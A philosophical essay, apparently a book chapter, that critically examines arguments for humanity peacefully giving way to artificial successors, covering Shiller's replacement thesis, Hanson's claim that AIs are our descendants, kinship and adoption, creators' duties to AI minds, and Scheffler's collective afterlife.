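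Blackford thinks that the species boundary matters little to Agar's own argument. Agar defines species by who can breed with whom, but he worries that people with very long lives would become more afraid of death or lose their attachments to those they love. Both could happen to people who were still having children with ordinary humans. Blackford also points out that human values don't necessarily include remaining human, since people may naturally chafe at their limits.

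Agar's examples work better against superhuman successors than against artificial ones. The ten billion minds can't breed with us, but they know our jokes, and if they also enjoy Austen and love their friends much as we do, they have the goods he mentions. His examples still weaken the successionist's case somewhat, because we can be less sure that successors' lives contain what we value the further they rise above ours, yet we gain less by replacing ourselves if they stay close to ours. But successors could live better than we do and keep those goods, for example by being free of cancer and dementia while still enjoying Austen.

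Bostrom goes further, arguing that our present values may already favour ways of living that we can't yet have. He cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. When the same survey asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. People's first answers about what they want may thus be a poor guide to what they would choose. He also imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees lakes, forests and the sea, and the villagers could reasonably expect so large a region to hold things of great value. Likewise, beings with greater abilities could live in many more ways than we can, and it would be surprising if all the best ways were available to us.

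The villagers can value the forests by their own standards, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human values can favour only lives like our present ones. But Bostrom is arguing that it could be good for us to *become* posthuman. He grants that Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's standards, without it being good for Bloggs to turn into Haydn, because Bloggs might not survive the change. He replies that a person could gain new abilities gradually while keeping her memories, projects and many of her relationships. The peaceful future offers no one that gradual change, because humans die out and others take their place.

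### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should make way for artificial beings because they would live better than we do, even if we don't benefit ourselves. The argument begins with two assumptions about these beings.

The case for replacing humans relies on two claims. The first is that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for love. The second is that designers will find it comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, not to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have, and are often cruel to each other.

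Shiller then appeals to a principle that many people accept, which he calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. It holds that we should not improve our own lives if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if what we do affects who will exist. The last clause deals with the non-identity problem. If we keep burning coal, people will move, meet and have children differently, so the people who suffer from the heat in 2200 would never have existed if we had stopped. Provided their lives are worth living, we have not made them worse off, yet burning the coal still seems wrong.

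From this he moves to the Future Beneficence Principle. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, again even if this affects who will exist. Shiller considers several reasons for accepting the first principle but not the second:

- **Doing harm may be worse than allowing it.** Shiller finds this distinction suspect. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because we confuse it with the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it, and neither principle says anything about intentions.
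- **Lowering people's well-being may be worse than failing to raise it.** But when our choice determines who will exist, there are no particular people whose well-being we lower or raise. We can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one. A duty not to choose the worse is then a duty to choose the better.
- **We may be obliged only not to push the future below its present course.** Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on our choice, it has no clear course apart from that choice.

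He adds that most large policies will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

This last point shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms or create a duty by themselves. The argument about lowering and raising is better, because it explains why the usual distinction fails. Even so, the two principles are not equally plausible when those affected are strangers. It would be wrong to bury waste that will poison aliens who land here in a thousand years, but it is much less clear that we ought to have fewer children so that the aliens can have the planet, even if they would enjoy it more. If we accept the Future Beneficence Principle partly because we picture our own descendants, it may not extend to artificial minds.

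Shiller applies the principle by comparing replacement to choosing a child. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents should choose whichever of their possible children they expect to have the best life. Shiller sees no reason to limit this to biological children. He argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that the land, energy and materials they use could support artificial lives that are much better. He concludes that once we can design such beings, and they use resources more efficiently than we do, we should bring about our own extinction and devote the resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

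Shiller suggests that humans could be replaced gradually, with each generation smaller than the last and the final humans having their artificial offspring for company. He doesn't defend forcing replacement on anyone, and it would not involve suicide. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing". He leaves open whether it would be a duty, and allows that a right to reproductive freedom may permit people to go on having biological children. But in a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth for the same reason, since wild animals suffer so much.

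### Objections and replies

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes our lives better, because an achievement means little if nothing could have gone wrong. He grants this, but doubts that humans happen to have the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will value their savings more. If some limits are good for a life, the designers of artificial successors can include them, even a gambling problem or a tendency to fail in love.

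The second objection is that we could perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to build new minds than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and artificial minds might need much less. This reply depends on its predictions about technology. If enhancing humans took about as much effort and resources as creating and sustaining artificial minds, the reason for preferring artificial minds would disappear.

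The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that designed beings could differ from one another far more than people do, and that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural diversity. It may also be unfair to create beings who live worse lives just to add variety. He adds that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

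Shiller ends with three ways a sceptic might resist his argument. The first is to deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. He finds the doubt about knowledge very reasonable, but it leaves the moral question open, and the sceptic would have to face that question if we came to understand minds better. The second is to hold that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. The third is to hold that our value is hard to replace. The only thing about us that Shiller thinks artificial beings must lack is our origin in undirected natural forces, and he finds it arbitrary to prize this above everything else.

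The reference argument is an objection to this last point, but it doesn't depend on a quality that designers couldn't copy. It can rest on attachment to a particular thing, as Cohen's case for keeping existing valuable things does. Shiller's remaining answer is that such attachments are a source of bias, which is an objection to premise 4, not premise 2.

### Whether people are replaceable

The philosopher Peter Singer calls a being replaceable if it can be permissible to kill it painlessly, provided that one also creates another whose life will be at least as good. Singer thought that animals without self-awareness were replaceable but that persons, who want to go on living, were not. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, agrees that persons are not replaceable but rejects Singer's explanation.

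The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why a newly created desire to live could not make up for a frustrated one. Singer answered that satisfying a new desire only makes up for having created it, just as there is no point in making yourself thirsty because you have plenty of water. McMahan objects that if this were true of all desires, satisfying them could at best bring us back to where we started and could never make a life positively good.

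According to McMahan, the strength of your interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely your mind now is connected to your mind then. A newborn is only weakly connected to its later self, whereas an adult's memories, plans and attachments create much stronger connections. He also thinks we have more reason to satisfy an existing person's interest than to produce the same benefit by creating someone new. Saving a woman of twenty who will then live to eighty produces sixty years of life, as does creating a person who will live to sixty, but few of us think the reasons for each are equally strong.

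Enough new people might still together outweigh one woman's interest in living, so McMahan adds a moral constraint against killing innocent people. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, but he thinks that, combined with the priority of existing interests, it means persons are never replaceable in practice.

None of this counts against Shiller's plan, which kills no one. Existing humans would live out their lives, and the choice would be between creating human children and creating artificial minds, none of whom yet exist or have interests. McMahan believes that we have some reason to create individuals who would live well. That reason seems to apply to artificial minds too, and to favour them if their lives would be better. The view that each person is irreplaceable is therefore compatible with replacing the species.

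People alive today have other interests that replacement might frustrate. On a desire theory, a woman who wants her family to go on is worse off if it doesn't, perhaps even if she never finds out. Mogensen notes that some desire theorists count only desires about states of affairs that essentially involve the person herself. Her wish for her own descendants to flourish would count, but a wish for *Homo sapiens* to continue might not. Shiller's principle applies only when it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, so frustrating these wishes counts against his conclusion, though perhaps not by much, because he expects the benefits of replacement to continue through every later generation.

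### How much extra weight humans would need

Suppose that the same resources could support 1,000 humans, each with a welfare of 60, or 3,000 artificial minds, each with a welfare of 90. The human future contains 60,000 units of welfare and the artificial future 270,000. Someone who multiplies human welfare by a weight *w* prefers the human future only if

60,000 × *w* > 270,000, so *w* > 4.5.

| How someone values welfare | Human future | Artificial future | Which she prefers |
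|---|---|---|---|
| All welfare counts equally | 60,000 | 270,000 | Artificial |
| Human welfare counts four times as much | 240,000 | 270,000 | Artificial |
| Human welfare counts five times as much | 300,000 | 270,000 | Human |
| Only human welfare counts | 60,000 | 0 | Human |

A weight of five is enough here, but it would not be if engineers halved the resources each artificial mind needs. There would then be 6,000 of them, with a total welfare of 540,000, and the weight would have to exceed nine. Enough happy artificial minds can outweigh humans at any fixed weight, unless the value counts only humans.

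Most of the 4.5 comes from population size, since there are three times as many artificial minds and each is one and a half times as well off. Someone who cares about the average quality of lives, not their number, would need a weight of only 1.5 to prefer the human future.

Doubt about consciousness also weakens the case for replacing humans. Suppose the artificial minds have the welfare they seem to have with probability *p*, and otherwise have none. With no extra weight for humans, their expected total exceeds 60,000 only if *p* is more than about 22%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if there is a 10% chance that the figure in a video is a real person, it is wrong to press a button that tortures him in exchange for ten dollars. A 10% chance of welfare may well be enough to forbid cruelty to an AI, but here it gives the artificial future an expected total of only 27,000, which is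 a poor reason to replace people who certainly have welfare.

Valuing only humans also has a drawback, because it implies that 1,000 humans whose lives are barely worth living are better than any number of flourishing artificial minds. But most people who want humanity to continue also want other minds to do well, and sharing resources between humans and artificial minds may do more to satisfy the two wishes combined than replacing humans would.

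Suppose we keep a tenth of the resources for humans. They support 100 people, with a total welfare of 6,000, and the rest support 2,700 artificial minds, with a total of 243,000. The combined total is 249,000, about 8% less than under full replacement. If we keep only a hundredth, the loss is about 0.8%. A hundredth of the resources that now support eight billion people would support roughly eighty million, about the population of Germany. That would satisfy someone who wanted humanity to go on, though not someone who wanted as many flourishing humans as possible, and the artificial minds would lose very little. Shiller's argument therefore supports sharing the planet with artificial minds much more strongly than it supports replacing humans altogether.

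## Whether AIs can be our descendants

If artificial minds are our children, their replacing us looks more like the young taking over from the old in a family. The wish for one's kin to live on might then come true in the peaceful future, even though no humans are left in it. Weighing human welfare against artificial welfare, by contrast, treats humans and artificial minds as rivals for the same planet.

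Moravec gave this idea its best-known name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He compared the machines of his day to newborns that needed constant parental attention, and he expected them to become as complex as humans within a century. He called them our "artificial progeny", though he also wrote that they would usurp us. He thought people's minds lacked proper heirs, because a person's genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but much of what the person has learned is lost at death. He thought intelligent machines could carry our culture forward without our biology, making our DNA obsolete.

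### Hanson's argument

"Progeny" could be just a metaphor, but the economist Robin Hanson means "descendants" literally. In 2023 he set out the argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*:

1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of her code for her behaviour and her descendants' behaviour.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture, not DNA.
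3. We are giving AIs many of these cultural genes, such as laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy, and AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they build.
4. So AIs are literally our descendants.
5. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even descendants who differ greatly from them.

Hanson concludes that people who want to fight AIs because they are strange are making "a huge evolutionary mistake". Our fear of strangers evolved to protect us from rivals who already live alongside us, and the AIs people fear did not yet exist. (He also suspects that this fear is mere in-group bias, which, according to *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, depends on whether AIs really are no more dangerous than future humans.)

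Hanson compares AIs to people who settle in space. He thinks it would be confused to forbid anyone to leave Earth on the grounds that the settlers would eventually outnumber the people who stayed and might kill them. Once both groups exist, each may have reason to favor itself, but for now our descendants could end up in either group, so we have no reason yet to favor one. He makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be poorly suited to space.

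Nobody doubts that the settlers would be our descendants, so the comparison doesn't help show that AIs are. It also doesn't show that we should ignore the danger. If a couple planning two children learned that the second would kill the first, they could decide to have only one without being hostile towards the second. Hanson's exception may also cover most people, since a woman who expects only human grandchildren may well expect them to do badly in a world that AIs run.

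### Stretching the word "descendant"

The first step is more doubtful than the third, which is a prediction about what AIs will inherit and is true by stipulation in the peaceful future. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defends the first step with a general theory of Darwinian selection, on which selection acts on anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency, and those later things are its descendants. He accepts some odd results. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop moving. A novel is also its author's descendant, since it resembles them in some ways and may lead other people to write similar novels. Hanson expects advanced AIs to be especially worthy descendants.

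Descent in this sense comes in degrees, so calling an AI our descendant tells us very little. We also need to know how much it has inherited from us, and whether that includes the things we care about. According to Hanson, a woman who hoped for grandchildren but got only novels influenced by her own would still have descendants, though she might understandably be disappointed.

One of Hanson's readers objected that few evolutionary biologists would use "descendant" this way, and that Hanson had given no reason to care about descendants of the new kind. The second objection is more serious. If an employer redefined "salary" to include praise, he could truthfully say that everyone's salary had gone up, but the staff would not have the extra money they wanted. Similarly, most people who want descendants have children and grandchildren in mind.

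*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) asks which line of descent Hanson means. Humans have several lines of inheritance, including DNA, culture and gut bacteria, but AIs inherit only from culture. These lines can conflict. The post attributes falling birth rates to such a conflict, arguing that ideas compete with children for people's resources and have been winning. In the peaceful future, culture gains ten billion new carriers while human DNA loses all of its carriers. Someone who says that "our" descendants flourish there is counting descent through culture, but a person who wants her family to go on may care more about descent through DNA.

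### Hamilton's rule

Biologists explain why animals help their relatives with a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that makes its carriers help a relative tends to spread if

*r* × *B* > *C*,

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *B* is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely than average the two are to share a gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for a parent and child, or for full siblings, and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a woman gives up having one child so that her sister can have three more. Then *r* × *B* is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours the sacrifice. If she does the same for a cousin, *r* × *B* is only 0.375, and selection opposes it.

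Her relatedness to an AI is zero, because an AI has no genes to share with her. Even if her sacrifice allowed the AI to make a billion copies of itself, *r* × *B* would still be zero. Storing her genome in the AI's memory would not change this unless someone used the genome to make people. Selection could favour helping an AI that helped her family in return, just as it could favour looking after a cow.

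Hanson could accept this and propose a cultural version of the rule, in which *r* measures shared culture. But relatedness is measured relative to the population average. An AI that learned from everyone's writing has roughly as much in common with this woman as any well-read stranger does, while her daughter shares her accent, recipes and way of arguing. So even if selection acted only on culture, it would usually favour helping the daughter over helping the AI. An AI that had learned mostly from the woman's own letters might be a closer cultural relative.

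Hamilton's rule doesn't support favouring all humans over AIs, either. A random human stranger is no more closely related to the woman than average, so her *r* to that stranger is also about zero.

It is also unclear why anyone should want what selection favours. Suppose a clinic offers a man the chance to father ten thousand children he will never meet. Selection would favour accepting, but he makes no mistake if he declines because he would rather bring up two. Hanson's "evolutionary mistake" is a mistake only for someone who aims to leave as many descendants as possible.

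The same is true of his opponents' appeals to biology. Nina Panickssery thinks her preference for her own kind is hardwired. A reader replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, but works hard to resist it. The evolutionary origin of a preference doesn't settle whether to act on it. People don't need an evolutionary justification for loving their children, and they don't have to love anything else just because selection would favour it.

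### What makes someone kin

If you hope to have descendants in the year 3000, you are probably hoping for an unbroken chain of parents and children. You can't be hoping for shared genes. A child gets half her DNA from each parent, so the expected share that a descendant inherits from you through any one line of descent is (1/2)ⁿ after *n* generations. After forty generations, or about a thousand years, that share is roughly one part in a trillion, and a descendant connected to you by only one line would almost certainly inherit none of your DNA. Whether an AI could be a link in the chain depends on what makes someone your child.

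Parents have agent-relative reasons to help their children, meaning reasons that other people may lack. These reasons might come from shared genes, having caused the child to exist, or a history of care. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has tried to use shared history to explain which relationships justify special concern.

Adoption supports his approach. Adoptive parents didn't cause their daughter to exist and are not her genetic parents, yet hardly anyone thinks they have less reason than other parents to put her first. But history doesn't seem to be all that matters. Suppose a hospital mixes up two newborn boys, and two couples each raise the other's son for ten years without knowing it. When they find out, most parents would not want to exchange the boys. They would probably still long to meet the son they never knew, and would feel some special duty to help him if he were in trouble.

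A clone helps separate genes from the other factors. Suppose someone steals a hair from a woman's brush and uses it to make a clone, who grows up in another country. The clone has all the woman's genes, so they are twice as closely related as a mother and daughter. The woman might be fascinated by the clone, but it would be strange if she cared twice as much about her as about her own daughter. Causing someone to exist doesn't seem to be enough either, since an embryologist who has helped create five thousand babies is not a parent to any of them.

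| Who it is | Shared genes | Caused to exist | History of care | Likely special concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adopted daughter | No | No | Yes | Full |
| A son whom strangers raised by mistake | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| A clone made in secret | Yes, all | Not knowingly | No | Little |
| An AI that learned partly from one's writing | No | Very slightly | No | Little or none |
| An AI one has brought up | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps full, if it has a mind that can love and suffer |

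A critic of Kolodny argues that he hasn't explained why shared history matters, and suggests that it matters because people who share a history shape each other. This suggestion counts against treating an AI as kin to everyone whose writing it learned from, because most of those writers shaped the AI without being shaped by it. Plato similarly influenced millions of readers who never influenced him, and we don't consider those readers his family.

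The last row of the table is the most promising for successionists. Suppose a woman alive today has a human daughter, who brings up an artificial son, who brings up artificial children. If adoption can make someone kin, the son is the woman's grandson and his children are her great-grandchildren. Her family could continue into the peaceful future without a break. This is a better argument than Hanson's because it relies on a sense of "child" that people already accept.

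For artificial minds to count as adopted children, they would need something like a childhood. If each of the ten billion minds came from its engineers fully formed and then moved in with a family, it would be more like a son-in-law than a son. Successionists could change the story so that humans raised the minds, and some people would then be satisfied that their families had continued. Others want biological descent, which adopting even a human child wouldn't give them.

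People alive today have no shared history with anyone born in 2600, so their concern for distant descendants is hard to justify on some accounts of partiality. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* summarises three accounts that the philosopher Simon Keller compares, using a fire in which you can save either your parents or two strangers. You might save your parents because they are "MY parents", because they are "my PARENTS", or because they are "MIKE AND JEAN". The first reason is based on your own projects, and it applies more easily to distant descendants, because someone can make it her project to keep her family going. The second is based on a relationship, which has hardly begun in the case of distant descendants. The third is based on particular people, so it can't apply to anyone we don't yet know.

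But people have different projects, and Hanson can include AIs in his while someone else leaves them out. Richard Sutton took a similar view in a September 2025 interview with Patel, who hosts a technology podcast. Sutton said it is "our choice" whether to call AIs our offspring and be proud of them, or to say they are not us and be horrified. Patel replied that even if we counted AIs as part of humanity, we might still not want to hand them power, since the Nazis were human too.

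I think Sutton is partly right, because adoption shows that people can choose their kin. But choosing involves more than deciding what to call someone. A couple who call a girl in another city their daughter but never visit her haven't adopted her.

### What creators owe the minds they make

Whoever makes an artificial mind may have duties towards it, whether or not it is anyone's descendant. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine that you build a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000 and maintain it for $10 a month. After a couple of years, you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and you reply that it owes you its life and should be grateful for the time it has had.

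Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the robot's case to that of a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son has lived happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, the couple decide to buy a boat instead of supporting him, so they kill him painlessly. Their excuse is that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay for him until he was eighteen. Nobody would accept this excuse, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think it is no better in the robot's case. They conclude that we would owe such an AI more than we owe a human stranger, because we would be responsible for its existence.

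We might also be responsible for what an AI is like. For example, its designers might be able to set its usual level of happiness. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that in most cases we would owe an AI more than an employer owes an employee. A parent's duties are a better comparison when the AI depends on its maker's support and develops under its maker's influence. If someone runs a simulated world with conscious inhabitants and can alter their minds or undo their deaths, the best comparison may be a god's duties to its creatures.

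Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024) extends the point to artificial life in general, comparing the duties of its creators to those of a parent or pet owner. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry that people will build human-grade AIs that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. They want AIs to be free to explore values we did not impose. Patel similarly thinks parents shouldn't decide that their daughter will run a particular company, but can teach her to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

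These duties don't make an AI our kin. A dog's owner owes it food and company, but it is not her descendant. Nor do the duties oblige us to let AIs replace us. A father owes his son a decent start in life, even an expensive one, but he doesn't have to disinherit his daughter to leave the son everything. Someone who rejects Hanson's argument can therefore still accept strict duties towards any conscious minds we create.

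### Who the parents are

When a company trains a model on the writing of millions of people, its engineers design and shape the model, its investors pay for it, and the writers supply most of what it learns. Schwitzgebel and Garza assign responsibility to people who create an AI, buy and launch it, or take it over from a previous caretaker. Writers who didn't know the company was using their work have done none of these things. Suppose a clinic secretly collected DNA from a million discarded coffee cups and combined it to make a child. We would hold the clinic responsible for her, but it would be odd to call each coffee drinker her parent.

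If the company's staff are the parents, the model descends from at most a few thousand people. For everyone else, a world of such models would be like a world populated entirely by another family's descendants. Hanson can reply that the model inherits from everyone's culture. But then nobody in particular is its parent, and it is hard to see how the model fulfils one woman's wish for her own family to continue.

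Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, says that creating Claude is in some ways like raising a child. But it adds that Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive that might affect which traits the company encourages. It says that Claude emerged primarily from "a vast wealth of human experience" and may be humanlike in many ways, "yet Claude is not a human". It describes Claude as a new kind of entity, distinct from both the robots of science fiction and "a digital human".

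Anthropic hopes that AI can help "our civilization" to become wiser, stronger and more compassionate. This presents Claude as a contributor to human civilization, and a contributor may or may not be a descendant. The company writes that the relationship between Claude and humanity is "still being worked out", and it asks what Claude and Anthropic owe each other without claiming to have a definite answer. It has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the models it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. It also acknowledges that deploying Claude to earn revenue raises ethical questions, though a parent who hired out a child for profit would face harder ones.

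All this supports the claim that Claude has a human inheritance more than the claim that it is our child. But it is only Anthropic's opinion, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to care how people see its product. Claude's account of the relationship would also be weak evidence, because Anthropic trains Claude on this document.

### Gaining a child and replacing one

Panickssery bases her case against replacement on how she values her family. She concedes that it would be hard to justify defining moral value in a way that requires biological humans. But she prefers her relatives to other people with similar traits, and she would never choose to have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. This preference doesn't depend on showing that her relatives are better than other people. She also expects most people to agree that everyone may prefer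 their own family, even though this means different people prefer different families.

Nearly everyone would refuse the trade she describes, but partly because of the killing and sterilising. Suppose instead her brother and his wife choose not to have children, live to ninety, and leave their house to gifted young strangers. She might be sad not to have nieces and nephews, but she wouldn't think anyone had traded her brother away.

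Panickssery's family example also differs from the replacement of a species, because most humans are strangers to her. Preferring her brother to a stranger doesn't imply preferring human strangers to artificial ones. If a history of care is what matters, an artificial friend of thirty years might have a stronger claim on her than a human she has never met. She says she also prefers her own kind, and many people probably do too, but the family example doesn't establish that preference.

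One of her readers suggested that we might come to love artificial successors as we love our grandchildren. The reader would want to meet them first, and to feel the joy people feel when they watch a child play and learn. This seems possible. But if a couple with a daughter have a son, they gain someone to love without losing her, and they would not have accepted him in exchange for her.

Even if Hanson is right that AIs are our descendants, his argument gives us a reason to welcome them but not to let them replace our human descendants, who also count on his account. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he considers descendants more worth indulging if they need our support and do little harm to our other descendants. By that standard, AIs that lived alongside humans would be more worth indulging than AIs that replaced them.

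Successionists can reply that nobody loses a daughter in the peaceful future. A couple have an artificial child instead of a human one, much as another couple might adopt instead of conceiving, and no existing child is replaced. This is a good answer for each couple considered separately. But when one couple adopts, other people still have babies, whereas if every couple raises only artificial children, there will eventually be no human children anywhere. A woman who would be delighted to have an artificial grandson might still want there to be human children in the world, even if none were related to her.

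## Legacy and the need for someone to come after us

In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, all humans have become infertile. The people already alive can expect to live out their lives, yet according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. The peaceful future also has no human babies, but someone comes after the last humans. Ten billion artificial heirs might help if James's characters despair because nobody will follow them, but may not if they despair because no *humans* will.

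### Two ways for humanity to end

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses the title phrase to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after you died. He thinks most people would feel profound dismay and see less point in much of what they were doing. He doubts that many would not care because they would be dead by then, or would add up all the joy and misery the asteroid would end to see whether the news was good on balance.

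Cancer research is one example. A cure may be decades away, and its value lies in sparing many people over a long time. Scheffler thinks either feature is enough to make a project vulnerable, so he expects the same of much other science, political activism and environmental protection.

The asteroid would also kill your children and friends, which would be horrifying by itself. Scheffler therefore adds James's infertility case, in which nobody dies early but no more children are born. He still expects "apathy, anomie, and despair", a phrase quoted in *Death and the Afterlife* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

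*Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (Cholbi, 2015) describes Samuel Scheffler's afterlife conjecture as the claim that many things would matter less to people if they stopped believing that humanity would outlive them. They would see less reason to do these things, feel less invested in them, and be less sure that they were worth doing. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists activities that the conjecture may cover, from medicine and theoretical physics to eating and drinking.

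Nobody has tested this prediction, and some philosophers doubt it. Harry Frankfurt thinks an artist could find it enormously satisfying to produce a great painting even if nobody would be around to admire it. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will cover the island soon after he dies, before anyone finds the scroll. Altshuler suspects that most people in that position would not bother to write a reply to Scheffler. How much people need someone to come after them probably depends on the person and the activity. Friends who play string quartets at home need it less than someone compiling a dictionary.

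Scheffler also argues that people know they will die and still value what they do, but would lose heart if they knew that no more strangers would be born. He concludes that in some respects the existence of those strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Altshuler objects that we have always known we would die, and have chosen projects that fit into a lifetime or that others can take over. A fair comparison would involve beings who had always thought themselves immortal and then learned that they would die. If one of them had been sailing around the universe to find out whether it was infinite, the news would ruin that project too. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't refute the conjecture.

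Cholbi suggests another explanation of our dismay, which is that we sympathise with the last generation, who will watch their projects fail and their loved ones die. If he is right, the peaceful future should trouble us much less, because its last humans grow old in comfort. But sympathy can't fully explain our dismay, since a person might be dismayed that humanity was ending even if she knew the last humans would be cheerful about it.

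We can't learn from either of Scheffler's cases whether we need *human* successors, because both remove humans and every other possible heir together. To find out, we have to change the infertility case.

### The infertility case with heirs

Suppose nobody can have children, but artificial minds like those in the peaceful future are ready to take over. In later work, Scheffler gives four kinds of reason to care about future generations, and they don't all apply equally well to these successors.

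Reasons of love come from our attachment to humanity. Someone who loves humanity wants humanity itself to survive, so artificial successors give her what she wants only if they continue it, and whether they do depends on what she thinks humanity is.

Reasons of interest come from the conjecture that much of what we do would lose its point without later people. We therefore have an interest in their existence. Scheffler denies that this is mere self-interest, since we have the interest partly because those people matter to us. Most of these reasons carry over to artificial heirs. For example, robots could meet an engineer's need for someone to cross a bridge designed to last two hundred years.

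We have reasons of value to want successors because we want the things we value to last. These reasons carry over to artificial successors when the thing we value can exist without humans, which is true of chess but not of midwifery.

Reasons of reciprocity come from mutual dependence. Later generations depend on us for their existence and for the state of the world they inherit, and we depend on them to give our activities a point. Artificial heirs would depend on us at least as much as children do, since we would also decide what they were like. But such dependence is a reason to treat our heirs well, whoever they are, not to choose artificial heirs over human ones.

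The heirs would therefore relieve some of the despair in James's world, though not equally for everyone. The engineer might feel much better. Someone who loved humanity might be glad that the world wouldn't be left empty but still feel the loss, like a football fan whose club has folded and who hears that a good rugby team will use the ground.

### Danaher's argument for artificial offspring

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial heirs could do what Scheffler's future generations do for us, and might do it better:

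1. The collective afterlife, meaning the lives that continue after we die, is an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to maintain what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to ensure a collective afterlife.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to ensure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning than having biological offspring is.
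5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Shiller wants to make way for artificial beings because their lives would be better than ours. Danaher thinks our own lives would mean more if we could expect such heirs. He treats this as a reason to create them, but allows that other considerations might outweigh it.

Danaher takes the first premise from Scheffler but changes it. Scheffler has human beings in mind, whereas Danaher defines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings" in conditions roughly like ours. These beings would perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, but they need not have had parents or a childhood. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*.

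To justify the change, Danaher points out that the infertility case upsets people even though the missing generations would have been strangers to them. He infers that genetic ties don't matter, as long as later beings live lives like ours, with similar values and projects. But the missing strangers would all have been human, so our dismay at their absence shows at most that we don't need a family tie to later generations. We might still need them to be human. A Welsh speaker who dreads the death of Welsh may not be related to any of the children who would speak it, but hearing that Breton, a closely related language, will survive wouldn't comfort her.

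Danaher also reruns the doomsday case with artificial beings. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a catastrophe will wipe them out thirty days after your death. He expects this to distress you about as much as Scheffler's original case, and concludes that we can be just as invested in artificial heirs. That may be true, but this version leaves no human heirs to hope for, so our distress shows how much we would mind losing the only heirs we had, not that we lost nothing when they replaced human ones. A widow who remarries may be heartbroken at the thought of losing her second husband, but her first husband's death was still a loss.

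In support of premise 4, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could do without oxygen, withstand radiation and live long enough to travel between stars, so they could outlast the Earth. They could also be tireless in pursuing science and art, and nobody would have to go through pregnancy to create them. But the tougher they are, the less they may resemble us, and Scheffler thinks that many human values depend on our being vulnerable. Danaher replies that his artificial beings would still face accidents, violence and power cuts. Those dangers may be enough for them to admire courage, but they might not understand much of a poem about growing old.

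Even if premise 4 is true, it gives us a reason to have artificial offspring *as well as* human ones. Suppose that humans have an 80% chance of lasting another ten thousand years, that artificial minds have a 90% chance, and that the fate of one doesn't affect the other. The chance that at least one of them lasts is

1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98.

Someone who cares only that *somebody* is there should therefore prefer keeping both humans and artificial minds, which gives a 98% chance of that, to keeping artificial minds alone, which gives 90%. The advantage would be smaller if the same disasters threatened both, and it could disappear if keeping humans endangered the artificial minds. Danaher says that it might be all for the better to pursue both paths, and he doesn't propose an end to human births.

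### Contributing to humanity or being attached to it

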